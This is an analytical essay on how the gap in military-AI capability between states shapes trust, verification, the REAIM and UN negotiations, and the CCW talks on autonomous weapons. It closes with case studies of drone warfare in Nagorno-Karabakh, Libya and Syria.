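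Missiles were fairly easy to limit because their silos were easy to recognise. In the 1970s, American and Soviet military missiles sat underground at isolated sites, while civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centres. Space weapons are much harder to tell apart from civilian equipment. A net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a device for catching an enemy's satellite, and the superpowers failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

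Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree to limit weapons. Their comparison holds other causes constant, and with 24 cases it remains possible that states simply want drones and cyber weapons too much to limit them. But desire alone does not easily explain the pattern, because states also badly wanted nuclear missiles and still agreed to limit them.

Most military AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons in the table. The same language model can summarise a procurement file or rank targets, and an inspector cannot tell which from the server. Whether a drone waits for a pilot's order may depend on software that its owner can replace overnight, so an inspection could be out of date by the next day. A missile silo takes months to build, and a state cannot copy it as it can software.

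Some parts of military AI are easier to check than others. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and satellites can often see the equipment that supplies them. But an observer can learn very little from the centre's location and size about what the engineers inside are training. The small models that run on drones do not need such a building.

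### Enough inspection can be too much

Vaynman and Volpe build on a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Vaynman described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but the same information can help it attack. Suppose inspectors need to see 60 per cent of a base to be sure it hides nothing, but the owner can safely show only 40 per cent. The two states will not reach an agreement, even if both sincerely want one.

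Targeting software is hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. To check that a system recommends only lawful targets, an inspector would want its test results, its records of past strikes and preferably the system itself. With those, a rival could learn which sensors the system uses, how quickly the army reacts and which disguises the software fails to recognise. Afina reports that participants from West Asia and the Middle East in the 2025 consultations saw calls for transparency conflicting with national security and military needs, and that privacy rules complicated both.

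Weaker states have some reason to fear inspectors from stronger ones. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The reports came a few weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing those inspections. Iraq had certainly hidden weapons programmes, so its complaints about spying were partly an excuse, but this one had a basis.

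A non-producer state has few AI secrets for inspectors to find, but it does have secrets about where its troops are and how it communicates. A technically advanced inspector will learn more from a brief visit than the non-producer would learn from a return visit to the producer. A treaty that grants both sides the same access can therefore give the producer much more information.

### Why shared information helps a non-producer less

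Even if the producer solves all these problems and hands over a full test report showing that its drones never fire without a human order, the neighbour still has to decide whether to believe the report.

Another example with invented numbers shows the difference that technical capacity makes. Suppose the neighbour starts with p = 0.5 and an honest producer's report always passes the neighbour's checks. A neighbour with engineers, a test range and some data of its own catches nine in ten false reports, so its confidence after a report passes rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. A neighbour without these resources catches only one in ten, so its confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.53.

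The better-equipped neighbour's trust is now just above the threshold of 0.9 from the earlier example. The neighbour without engineers received the same report from the same honest producer, but its trust has barely changed. It is also more likely to have a threshold as high as 0.9. The capability gap thus raises the trust a less capable state needs and weakens the evidence that could create it.

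More computing power would not solve this quickly. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, Rachel Adams argued in her talk at the Seoul summit that donated computing resources might do little to close the gap. She also argued that adapting foreign models to local conditions takes skills and money that are in short supply. A state would need much the same skills to check a test report. It could instead ask a neutral expert to check it, but it would then have to trust the expert.

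A less capable state may also struggle to reassure its rivals. In *Trust by Design?*, Branka Marijan (2025) imagines an autonomous drone that misclassifies something and strays beyond its zone, leading the other side to assume that an attack has begun. If the drone belongs to an importing state, its officers may be unable to explain the fault because they lack the records or don't know how to read them. A producer could investigate and show its findings to a rival. Without that evidence, the importer can only say that it was an accident, which the rival may doubt because other states have lied about such incidents.

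### What officials and experts named as sources of distrust

In the 2025 consultations, participants said that trust-building had to begin with identifying the sources of distrust. Afina's summary lists several sources but doesn't rank them or give the number of participants who mentioned each.

Secrecy is one reason states are hard to reassure. Participants wanted a shared collection of real examples of how armed forces use AI, both to learn from and to build confidence. But they recognised that confidentiality made armed forces reluctant to contribute, and had not settled how much anyone should have to share. Marijan reports a similar complaint that governments have disclosed little about using decision-support systems in Gaza and Ukraine, so most of what the public knows comes from journalists. One report suggested that Israeli operators sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target,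 but Marijan cautions that without disclosure nobody can tell how typical this was.

This sort of secrecy creates more distrust in states that can find out less for themselves. The United States can use satellites and intercepted signals to learn about another army's methods, while a small state relies mostly on news reports. Participants did not put it this way, and some secrecy just hides embarrassing facts from a government's own voters.

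Participants also saw actual and perceived differences in power as a problem, and argued that states could address them only in neutral settings. Those from West Asia and the Middle East said large technology companies were part of the problem because the companies' size and resources keep growing. This concern overlaps with buyers' distrust of suppliers, but these participants saw the companies as powers that states had to deal with even if they bought nothing from them.

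Several participants also complained that the REAIM summits were led by the West, and some therefore feared double standards. The summit texts are not binding, so each state can choose what to implement. Participants pointed out that the texts expect no more of states with advanced AI than of states without it.

That last complaint has some merit. A rule that every state should test its systems thoroughly adds little work for a producer that already does so, but a great deal for a ministry with one engineer. A producer can also ignore an inconvenient part of a voluntary text with few consequences, while a weaker state that does the same may find it harder to obtain aid or equipment. Afina reports the fear that producers apply the texts selectively but gives no examples, so it is unclear whether they have done so.

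The complaint is also more about the forum than about military AI. For decades, governments have accused Western-led institutions of double standards over trade, nuclear weapons and international courts. Some of the same officials would probably have made the same complaint if the REAIM summits had been about naval mines.

### Allies that cooperate despite the gap

States with unequal capability can still cooperate, as NATO members do. The United States has far more computing power, satellites and military software than any of its allies, yet they share intelligence and plan operations with it, and the alliance bought its version of Maven from an American company.

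Part of the explanation is that allies have a common enemy, which changes the weaker state's payoffs. The earlier threshold of 0.9 came from R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −8. If the weaker state would face an invasion without an ally, and P therefore fell to −7, P − S would be 1 and the threshold would drop back to 0.5. A state in danger can sensibly rely on a partner it only half trusts, as Ukraine did when it kept using American intelligence after the pause of March 2025.

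A powerful state can also send its partners larger signals of reassurance than a weaker state can. Kydd's 2005 book applies his theory to the early Cold War and stresses Washington's efforts to reassure Western Europe, which worried about a revived Germany and American abandonment as well as the Soviet Union. Kydd argues that a dominant power can create cooperation if the others find it trustworthy enough. Stationing troops in Germany was expensive and put Americans in danger, so it was better evidence of commitment than a treaty signature.

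Alliances therefore show that inequality does not always prevent trust. They are a weaker test of the verification problem, because allies do not usually ask one another to limit their weapons. Poland does not need to inspect American targeting software to feel safe from it. A state that fears the software's producer does need the evidence an inspection would provide, and an alliance with another country will not supply it.

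The closest thing to a test between rivals involves two strong states. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily verify the other's compliance, but each probably has its own reasons to prefer keeping the promise to breaking it (R > T). Participants in the consultations saw this as easy progress that other nuclear-armed states could follow. The agreement shows that states can make useful promises without inspection when they have little to gain from cheating, but it gives a non-producer much less evidence about promises that a producer would profit from breaking.

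### Capability or past conduct

Another explanation for distrust is that states judge one another mainly by their past behaviour. On this view, the capacity gap matters little, and a powerful state with a good record will not worry its neighbours.

Denmark's relations with the United States support this view. For decades, Danish governments trusted the United States more than almost any other partner, despite the enormous gap in capability. In January 2025, President Trump declined to rule out taking Greenland, a Danish territory, by force. That December, Denmark's defence intelligence service warned in its annual assessment that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. American capability had hardly changed in those eleven months, so Danish confidence must have changed because of what American leaders said and did.

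India and Pakistan, by contrast, distrusted each other long before either army had any AI. Their distrust dates from 1947 and several wars, and both governments would probably doubt each other's promises even if they had identical software. Participants in the consultations seem to have agreed that history matters, because they wanted talks to set aside historical experiences that might stall them.

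The distrust between the United States and China also comes in good part from conduct. At a UNIDIR conference in March 2025, Marijan reports, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for trust-building but complained that Washington was pressing its allies not to sell advanced chips to China. He was objecting to a policy, but that policy is meant to preserve a lead in capability, so the case does not cleanly separate the effect of conduct from that of unequal capability.

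A state's record mostly affects p, the confidence that others have in it, while the capacity gap mostly affects the threshold, the confidence they need. Denmark's threshold was probably always high, but this did not matter as long as its confidence was higher still. A producer with a bad record and a large lead is the hardest to accept, because others need a lot of confidence in it and have little.

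The two causes are not fully independent either, because a capacity gap makes some kinds of misconduct possible. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought a Swiss company, Crypto AG, in 1970. The company sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including India and Pakistan, and the two agencies had rigged the machines to let them read customers' messages. Most customers lacked the cryptographers to discover this, so they kept using the machines for decades. If one of those customers now receives a reassuring test report from a producer, it has reason to worry about both past deception and its own limited ability to check the report.

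## What the gap does to international agreements on military AI

A state that trusts others enough to accept an agreement on military AI still needs officials to help write it. They have to attend the talks, read the draft, get several ministries to agree on a position and defend it when others object. Many governments are poorly equipped for this, so the capacity gap could weaken agreements even where trust is high enough. Rivalry is the other likely cause of weak agreements. The United States, China and Russia compete in military AI, and smaller states may avoid a text that a protector dislikes or an enemy ignores. There have been enough signatures and votes since 2024 to compare the two explanations.

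### Who endorsed the REAIM texts

In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States and Ukraine, endorsed the non-binding *Blueprint for Action*, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. Roughly 30 others, including China, sent a government representative but did not endorse it. In A Coruña on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint declaration, and the United States and China declined, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The share of attending governments that signed on fell from about two-thirds to about two-fifths.

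The lists of endorsing countries keep growing after a summit ends, because some governments need weeks or months to approve a text. The fair comparison is therefore between closing days, when A Coruña had 35 countries and Seoul had about 60. The later list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45 countries, which is still about a quarter fewer than Seoul's closing-day count.

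Of the 45 signatories, 31 are in Europe or on its edge, counting Türkiye, Armenia and Georgia. Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines and Pakistan also signed, as did Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal in Africa and Chile, Ecuador and Panama in Latin America. None of the Gulf states signed, and neither did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria or South Africa.

The United States is the most important country that endorsed in Seoul but not in A Coruña. Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the only European Union members missing from Spain's list. All but Slovakia border Russia, rely heavily on American protection, and had decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. These governments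 seem to have put freedom of action and good relations with Washington first. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed in A Coruña, though Finland was leaving the mine treaty too. Ukraine also signed while at war.

The text had also become more demanding. REAIM's declaration, *Pathways to Action*, invites governments to conduct legal reviews, keep audit trails, train operators before they use a system and name a responsible official in each relevant department. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off. Some of the fall in endorsements may therefore reflect these heavier demands rather than less interest, and states with few officials would find the demands hardest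 to meet.

### Why non-producer states held back

In the 2025 consultations, UNIDIR asked governments why they had or had not endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul. Afina reports that governments with an existing policy on AI found it easier to align with the texts. Others did not endorse them because they had no national position, and some of these were still waiting for their national AI strategy.

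Timing made this worse. A few governments had commented on the Seoul draft online before the summit, but a few others said they first saw the text at the summit. Endorsement can require several levels of clearance in more than one ministry, which no delegation can obtain in two days. Quarrels between ministries that had each received an invitation added to the difficulty. Consulting everyone early, however, gives the host more comments to reconcile.

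Some delegates had trouble getting visas, and others had to negotiate in English. These problems fall mostly on poorer states but are also the cheapest to solve. A host can translate a draft and send it out three months early for little money, without waiting for anyone to train engineers.

Some participants also objected to the substance of the texts, which they thought paid too little attention to the AI divide, meaning states' unequal access to the technology and the skills to use it. Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing risks. Several of them also opposed the Seoul text's mention of nuclear weapons because they feared it could make those weapons seem legitimate. The region has been a nuclear-weapon-free zone for decades.

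Many governments in all regions preferred to negotiate at the UN, where every member has a seat and the rules of procedure are clear. They did so partly on principle and partly for lack of money. A ministry that can afford to send one person abroad a few times a year can't follow REAIM, the First Committee and the CCW properly, so it prioritizes the forum where its vote counts. Afina also notes that many governments that did not endorse the Seoul text kept coming to the consultations, so their refusal did not mean they rejected the whole initiative.

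The A Coruña text offers a rough test of these reasons, because its drafters addressed two of the objections. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and in two paragraphs on capacity the endorsing states promise to help "bridge gaps between and within regions" and to promote training, regional centres and technology cooperation while "recognizing existing asymmetries". Even so, only three Latin American and four African countries are on Spain's list.

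Better wording was evidently not enough, though it may have come too late. The Latin American consultation took place in December 2025, two months before the summit, which left officials little time to get clearance at home. The promise was also vague, with no sum of money, provider or deadline. Officials may also have given their reasons partly out of politeness. It is easier to tell a host "We have no national position yet" than "we do not want to annoy Washington", and it is hard to find out which is true at a consultation run by the sponsors.

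### What the same governments did at the General Assembly

The picture looks very different at the UN, where states have voted on several resolutions on related subjects. The December 2025 figures below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2024 figure from HCSS, a Dutch think tank.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
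|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command and control, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Members of the scientific panel on civilian AI, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |
| Russian text on civilian AI, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 |

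In December 2025, nearly four times as many states voted for the resolution on military AI as later appeared on the A Coruña list. The two numbers are not directly comparable. Every member already has a mission in New York, so voting there requires no travel, and a yes vote does not commit a state to review weapons or appoint an official. Brazil, India and South Africa could vote for further talks without accepting any set of principles.

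That gap between 167 and 45 is good evidence that many non-producer states are willing to take part when doing so requires little of them, but weak evidence that 167 states want the same rules. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate said his country had voted yes but disliked the phrase "responsible use", since member states had never agreed what it meant. Egypt, which also voted yes and belonged to the core group behind the text, wanted stronger language on human control and more weight on risks than on opportunities. India supported the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs about human rights law, which it says does not govern armed conflict.

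Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows another sign of thin participation. In the committee, 173 states voted on the military AI text as a whole, but only 154 to 158 voted on each of the paragraphs for which the site gives results. Some delegates may have arrived late. Others may have had instructions from their capitals only on the whole text, as one would expect of small missions in a committee that handled 63 drafts and 160 requests for separate votes that autumn.

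In December 2025, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi cast the five votes against the resolution. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Russia had also voted against in 2024, while the United States had voted in favour (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained, though it had refused the Seoul text and would soon refuse the one in A Coruña.

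These are not the states with the least capacity. Three of them are leading producers, and their diplomats justified the vote at length, so a lack of lawyers doesn't explain it. Burundi has little capacity, but so do most of the African states that voted yes.

The vote on nuclear command and control is even harder to explain by capacity. The Assembly's resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. Nine states voted against it: the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The first six have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, almost certainly do. France and Britain both signed in A Coruña. The United States had already accepted human control in its 2024 understanding with China, so it was rejecting an instruction from the Assembly more than the idea itself.

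### What the Assembly offered on the AI divide

In its 2024 resolution, the General Assembly resolved to bridge divides between countries on responsible military AI. It also called on states to help developing countries "on a voluntary basis" by exchanging good practices and lessons learned, according to United Nations coverage of the committee. These exchanges help a state that already has a few people able to apply the lessons, but they do not pay for those people.

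Resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025, updated that text. The Dutch delegate, whose country sponsored both resolutions with South Korea, said the main new element was a three-day meeting in Geneva, open to all states as well as companies, researchers and civil society. The sponsors called this a gradual approach that would respect the different paces at which states move. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs said it would then write a factual summary for the First Committee.

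The secretariat estimated that the meeting would cost 77,600 dollars: 65,700 for interpretation and documents, 9,500 for staff travel and 2,400 for a sound technician. None of the money was for helping poorer states attend. On the same day, the committee approved a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, including a portal for capacity-building, with first-year costs of nearly a million dollars.

Russia doubted beforehand that the Geneva meeting of 15 to 17 June 2026 would be useful. Its delegate said that talks on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 had amounted to a few states repeating known positions. The United States did not attend the Geneva meeting. According to Klare, participants considered options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these,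 and Russia's representative rejected any binding measure. Most agreed that more consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly that autumn.

Russia's prediction was partly right, in part because of Russia's own actions. But many participants had fewer established positions to repeat than the Russian delegate implied. For a government without a policy, three days of hearing how armies use targeting software may be worth more than another resolution. The value of those three days depends on who attended and what they did at home afterwards, so it cannot be judged by counting agreed measures.

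### How consensus gives a few producers the last word

Autonomous weapons are the one military use of AI on which states have come close to negotiating a treaty. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group finished three years of work on possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states that by then supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

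Support broadened over the following weeks. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African countries, called for binding rules in early September. On 22 October, 50 countries including France, itself a producer, said that human control over the use of force was urgent. A week later, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. Earlier in October, the United States had instead proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

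The review conference in Geneva in November then produced the two-year mandate but left its legal force open. Around 100 countries had backed regulation there, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The parties compromised on the mandate's wording, agreeing to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to an account by the Swiss broadcaster RTS relayed in Al-Ahed News' *Countries Agree to Develop Int'l Framework on Autonomous Weapons*.

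The CCW decides by consensus, so three states can block a rule that 100 others support. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this affects the content of an agreement. Suppose every possible rule has a strictness from 0 (no new rule) to 10 (a complete ban). Each state has a preferred strictness and accepts any rule closer to its preference than 0 is. A state that prefers 8 therefore accepts any rule on the scale, while a state that prefers 1 accepts rules only up to 2.

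Suppose states rate rules on military AI by strictness, with 0 meaning no rule. If 100 states prefer 8 and three prefer 1, a majority vote produces a rule of 8, while consensus cannot produce anything above 2, because the three would rather have no rule than one stricter than that. Adding 50 more states that prefer 8 changes neither result. If the three come to rely on autonomous weapons and prefer 0, no rule can pass by consensus.

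The September text seems to reflect this constraint. Russia and the United States did not block a description of autonomous weapons or the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. In return, the group gave up references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable. It also narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law. The 70 parties in the majority had wanted much of what the group removed.

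The model leaves out the possibility that states will go outside the forum when they want more than its members will agree to. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada and others negotiated a complete ban outside it. Most of the world's states have joined the ban, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would include fewer producers, and the withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that even committed members reconsider when a dangerous neighbour stays out. Still, the possibility of such a treaty gives the majority some leverage, because a producer that blocks everything in Geneva may lose any influence over what others write elsewhere. This may be one reason the conference produced a mandate at all.

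Consensus rules in principle let Sierra Leone object as effectively as Russia, but in practice a large delegation can use its veto more easily. The expert group finished in the early hours of 5 September, and the review conference ran past four in the morning, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russian objections over procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier that week. Delegations with several lawyers can work in shifts through such a week, but a lone diplomat who leaves to sleep can't object to what is proposed in the meantime.

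The gap has some effect even here, but three capable states stopped the binding rules, using a procedure that allowed them to. They did not represent producers in general, because France wanted urgent action and China has been careful not to commit itself. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China says it favours binding rules "when conditions have matured". That wording lets China appear to side with the majority while the others take the blame.

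### The American case against a global regime

When the United States voted against resolution 80/58, its delegate said the country would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". He argued that the resolution could lead towards a global regime with central control over a critical technology and American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. He added that the United States had its own rules, had been the first country to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, and was willing to discuss the subject outside the UN.

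When the Assembly approved the members of the civilian scientific panel in February 2026, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that her government would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP, 2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. America's European and Asian allies voted yes, as did Russia and China.

The resolution itself was a poor example of central control, since it only arranged a meeting and a summary, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. But the American argument was about where the process would lead, and that argument has some merit. Informal talks do sometimes lead to rules. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts, and twelve years later the parties have a mandate to develop an instrument. Still, no treaty can bind the United States unless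 it joins, and in the CCW it could also block the text. It could nevertheless come under pressure, for instance if allies that have accepted a rule become reluctant to operate with American forces that have not.

The United States declined to sign the REAIM text in A Coruña three months after it offered to talk outside the UN, which made that offer much less convincing. REAIM is voluntary, outside the UN and led mostly by American allies, so the US objection seems broader than a dislike of one institution. In 2024, when it also led the world in military AI, the United States endorsed a similar text in Seoul and voted for the first UN resolution. Between those decisions and the refusals, the government in Washington changed and its view of the competition with China hardened.

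### The fear that rules will favour today's leaders

Some states that are behind in military AI distrust rules because the rules could keep them behind. Iran's delegate made a version of this argument in November 2025, saying that every state had an inalienable right to develop new technologies, that a few countries must not monopolise them, and that the "ambiguous notion of responsible application" was selective and restrictive. Mexico's delegate objected instead to an asymmetry between countries that already use military AI and those that do not, with the sponsors deciding in advance what "responsible" means.

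Iran argues that rules would preserve the leaders' position, but China makes the same objection to the absence of rules. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the American representative rejected global management of AI at the Security Council in September 2026, and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that this position served an attempt by some major powers to keep their lead through monopoly. President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everybody else in AI and intended to stay there.

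Whether an international rule on military AI favours the states that have the technology or those that lack it depends on what the rule restricts. A rule about who may obtain a technology favours those who already have it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons and required all other parties to do without them, and India has refused to join partly for that reason. Export controls on chips work in a similar way. A limit on use, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, mostly restricts the states that have such weapons or soon will. A requirement for thorough testing lies somewhere in between, and is hardest on poor armies.

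The CCW has mainly discussed limits on use, which give non-producers little reason to fear being held back, and most of them seem to agree. Algeria could hardly have called for binding rules on behalf of Africa if African governments had thought such rules would hold them back. The fear makes more sense for states that expect to become producers. It may explain part of India's caution, although India has not put it in those terms. The deletion of "design and development" from the September text spared these states as well as those that already run large weapons laboratories.

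Mexico's worry about definitions is better founded. The countries that sponsor the REAIM process chose most of its terms, and "responsible use" was then used in the UN resolutions. Russia's delegate complained that the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach. That complaint is self-interested, coming from a government that also objects to "exaggerating" the risks of AI. But a government that joins the talks in 2027 will find the basic terms already chosen and will need experienced diplomats to change them.

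### A Russian text on access to civilian AI

If states were divided mainly by shortages of technology, a resolution on sharing it should unite the developing countries. Russia proposed one in the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, and the committee approved it on 24 November 2026. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The resolution's 13 points included support for the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, but did not cover military uses. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the text also called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against a monopoly by a handful of companies and states.

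The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, China and India voted in favour. These totals and the account of the debate come from Russian officials and media. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said Western states had used "various tricks" to delay important decisions. CNews reports that Western states objected most to the passages on sharing technology and assisting development. The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December.

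Fewer than half of the participating states supported a text containing what many non-producers had asked for. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 developing countries must have voted no, abstained or stayed away. According to Vedomosti, 140 countries had supported a Chinese resolution with a similar aim, which the Assembly adopted in July 2024.

The sponsor probably explains much of the difference. Many governments saw a vote for the Russian text as a small diplomatic success for a country at war with its neighbour. Western states also had a concrete reason to object, since their companies own much of the technology in question. The panel itself can't have been the problem, because America's allies had voted for its members nine months earlier. The comparison with the Chinese text is imperfect, because the wording differed and relations between the powers had worsened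 in the meantime. Even so, the vote shows that a common interest in access does not keep the poorer states united once a major power sponsors the draft.

### Capacity or rivalry

Lack of capacity is most convincing as an explanation for the low level of REAIM endorsement outside Europe. Officials from several regions described the same obstacles, which would exist even if the major powers got on well. Lack of capacity does not explain the fall in endorsements between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. States did not lose their lawyers and strategies in those 17 months, and African governments were gaining strategies. A more demanding text, the American refusal to endorse it and nervousness among allies are more likely causes, and only the first has much to do with capacity.

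The American reversal is the clearest evidence for rivalry, or at least for politics at the top. The United States became more capable between 2024 and 2026, but it was far ahead of nearly every other country throughout, so its technological lead can't by itself explain why it agreed in 2024 and refused in 2026.

Rivalry does not always prevent agreement. In November 2025 the UN First Committee approved a permanent cybersecurity forum without a vote. The United States, Russia and Iran all accepted it, although cyber capabilities are unequal too and these powers attack one another's networks. States had spent more than four years preparing the forum in a working group. It operates by consensus, so no major power can be outvoted. Iran's delegate said that after 25 years of talks, states still disagreed about how international law applies to cyberspace. The major powers will apparently accept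 a permanent forum if it cannot bind them.

If every government had a trained team and a finished policy, the next REAIM list would probably be longer and the comments on drafts better, but the United States, Russia and Israel could still stop binding rules in Geneva. Ending the rivalry alone would give the CCW a better chance of a mandate to negotiate, but a ministry with one disarmament officer would still see some drafts too late to clear them.

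The two causes also make each other worse. When the major powers disagree, they and their allies start competing processes and propose rival texts, and officials have to read each one. In November 2026 the CCW conference in Geneva ended on a Saturday, and the vote on the Russian resolution in New York followed on the Tuesday. A large foreign ministry has different people for each, but in a small one the same officer may have had only the weekend to work out what her government thought about both.

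## What the gap changes in armed conflict

Governments have agreed on few limits on military AI, so the wars since 2020 show fairly directly what the capacity gap does in combat. People who worry about the gap say it makes wars more one-sided, speeds up escalation, drives neighbours into arms races and exposes weak states to armed groups.

Most of the evidence on these claims comes from drone warfare, and people flew most of the drones by remote control. When an army with drones defeats an army without them, the victory shows the value of drones, but it is evidence about AI only where software did work that a pilot or analyst would otherwise have done.

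### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked to recover Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside its recognised borders that Armenian forces had held since the war of 1991 to 1994. It won in 44 days, and videos of its drones destroying Armenian tanks and missile launchers made the war famous.

Many of those videos came from the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which a crew on the ground flies by remote control. Azerbaijan had also bought about 240 Israeli loitering munitions, some of which needed less human help. The Harop can scout and strike autonomously, according to DroneXL's *India Pakistan Drone Conflict Escalates* (2025). It can attack a radar by following the radar's own signal, a technique much older than today's AI. The war therefore involved much automation, but there is little sign of software that had learned from data to recognise targets.

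*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs how Azerbaijan's drones got through Armenian air defences. Azerbaijan converted old Antonov An-2 light aircraft into remotely piloted decoys and flew them towards Armenian positions. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, which revealed the radars' positions. Azerbaijan then hit the radars with loitering munitions and with missiles that home in on radar signals, while Turkish jammers blinded those that still worked. After that, the TB2 drones could fly in relative safety, and Armenia shot down only two.

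Neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan built the weapons that mattered, so a gap in producing AI cannot explain the war's outcome. The two countries spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 gas-rich Azerbaijan was spending 2.2 billion dollars a year and Armenia 638 million. Most of Armenia's air defences were designed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its short-range batteries sometimes detected a drone but did not fire, partly because the different systems shared so little data. Turkey also sent Azerbaijan skilled troops, and some sources say Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Late in the war Armenia brought in Russian jamming equipment and newer missiles. These worked, but Armenia had too few of them.

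### Whether drones help the weak or the strong

Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues tested three popular beliefs about drones: that they favour the attacker, that they let weak armies match strong ones, and that they make ground combat unnecessary. They compared the Syrian civil war, the fighting over western Libya in 2019 and 2020, and the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Enthusiasts had cited all three wars as proof of a drone revolution, so beliefs that failed there would probably fail elsewhere. The wars also differed in air defences, jamming and troop skill, which let the researchers see which factors were associated with success.

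Libya is the most useful comparison, because the same model of drone did badly and then well. In mid-2019 Turkey gave the government in Tripoli twelve TB2s. Khalifa Haftar's opposing Libyan National Army had Russian-made air defences supplied by the United Arab Emirates and destroyed nearly all of the drones within months. In November Turkey added anti-aircraft missiles, a jamming system and trained crews. The government's drones could then fly again and helped end the siege of Tripoli. Even so, the government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020.

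During the battle for Idlib, Turkey tracked Syrian soldiers through their mobile phones. It lost much of its advantage when the soldiers put their phones away and sent messages on paper.

Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones usually strengthen the side that is already stronger, because they work well only when supported by jammers, sensors, communications and skilled people. A state that imports drones may be able to afford them but not this support. But an ally can supply it, as Turkey did in Libya and Azerbaijan.

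The study covers only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, is mainly about remote piloting, relies heavily on press and open-source reports, and predates most of the fighting in Ukraine. In 2021, a UN panel made the best-known claim of autonomy in these wars. It reported that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked Haftar's retreating troops, and it called the drones lethal autonomous weapons. The panel did not establish that the drones had picked their own targets, and the manufacturer said they needed an operator.

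### Ukraine

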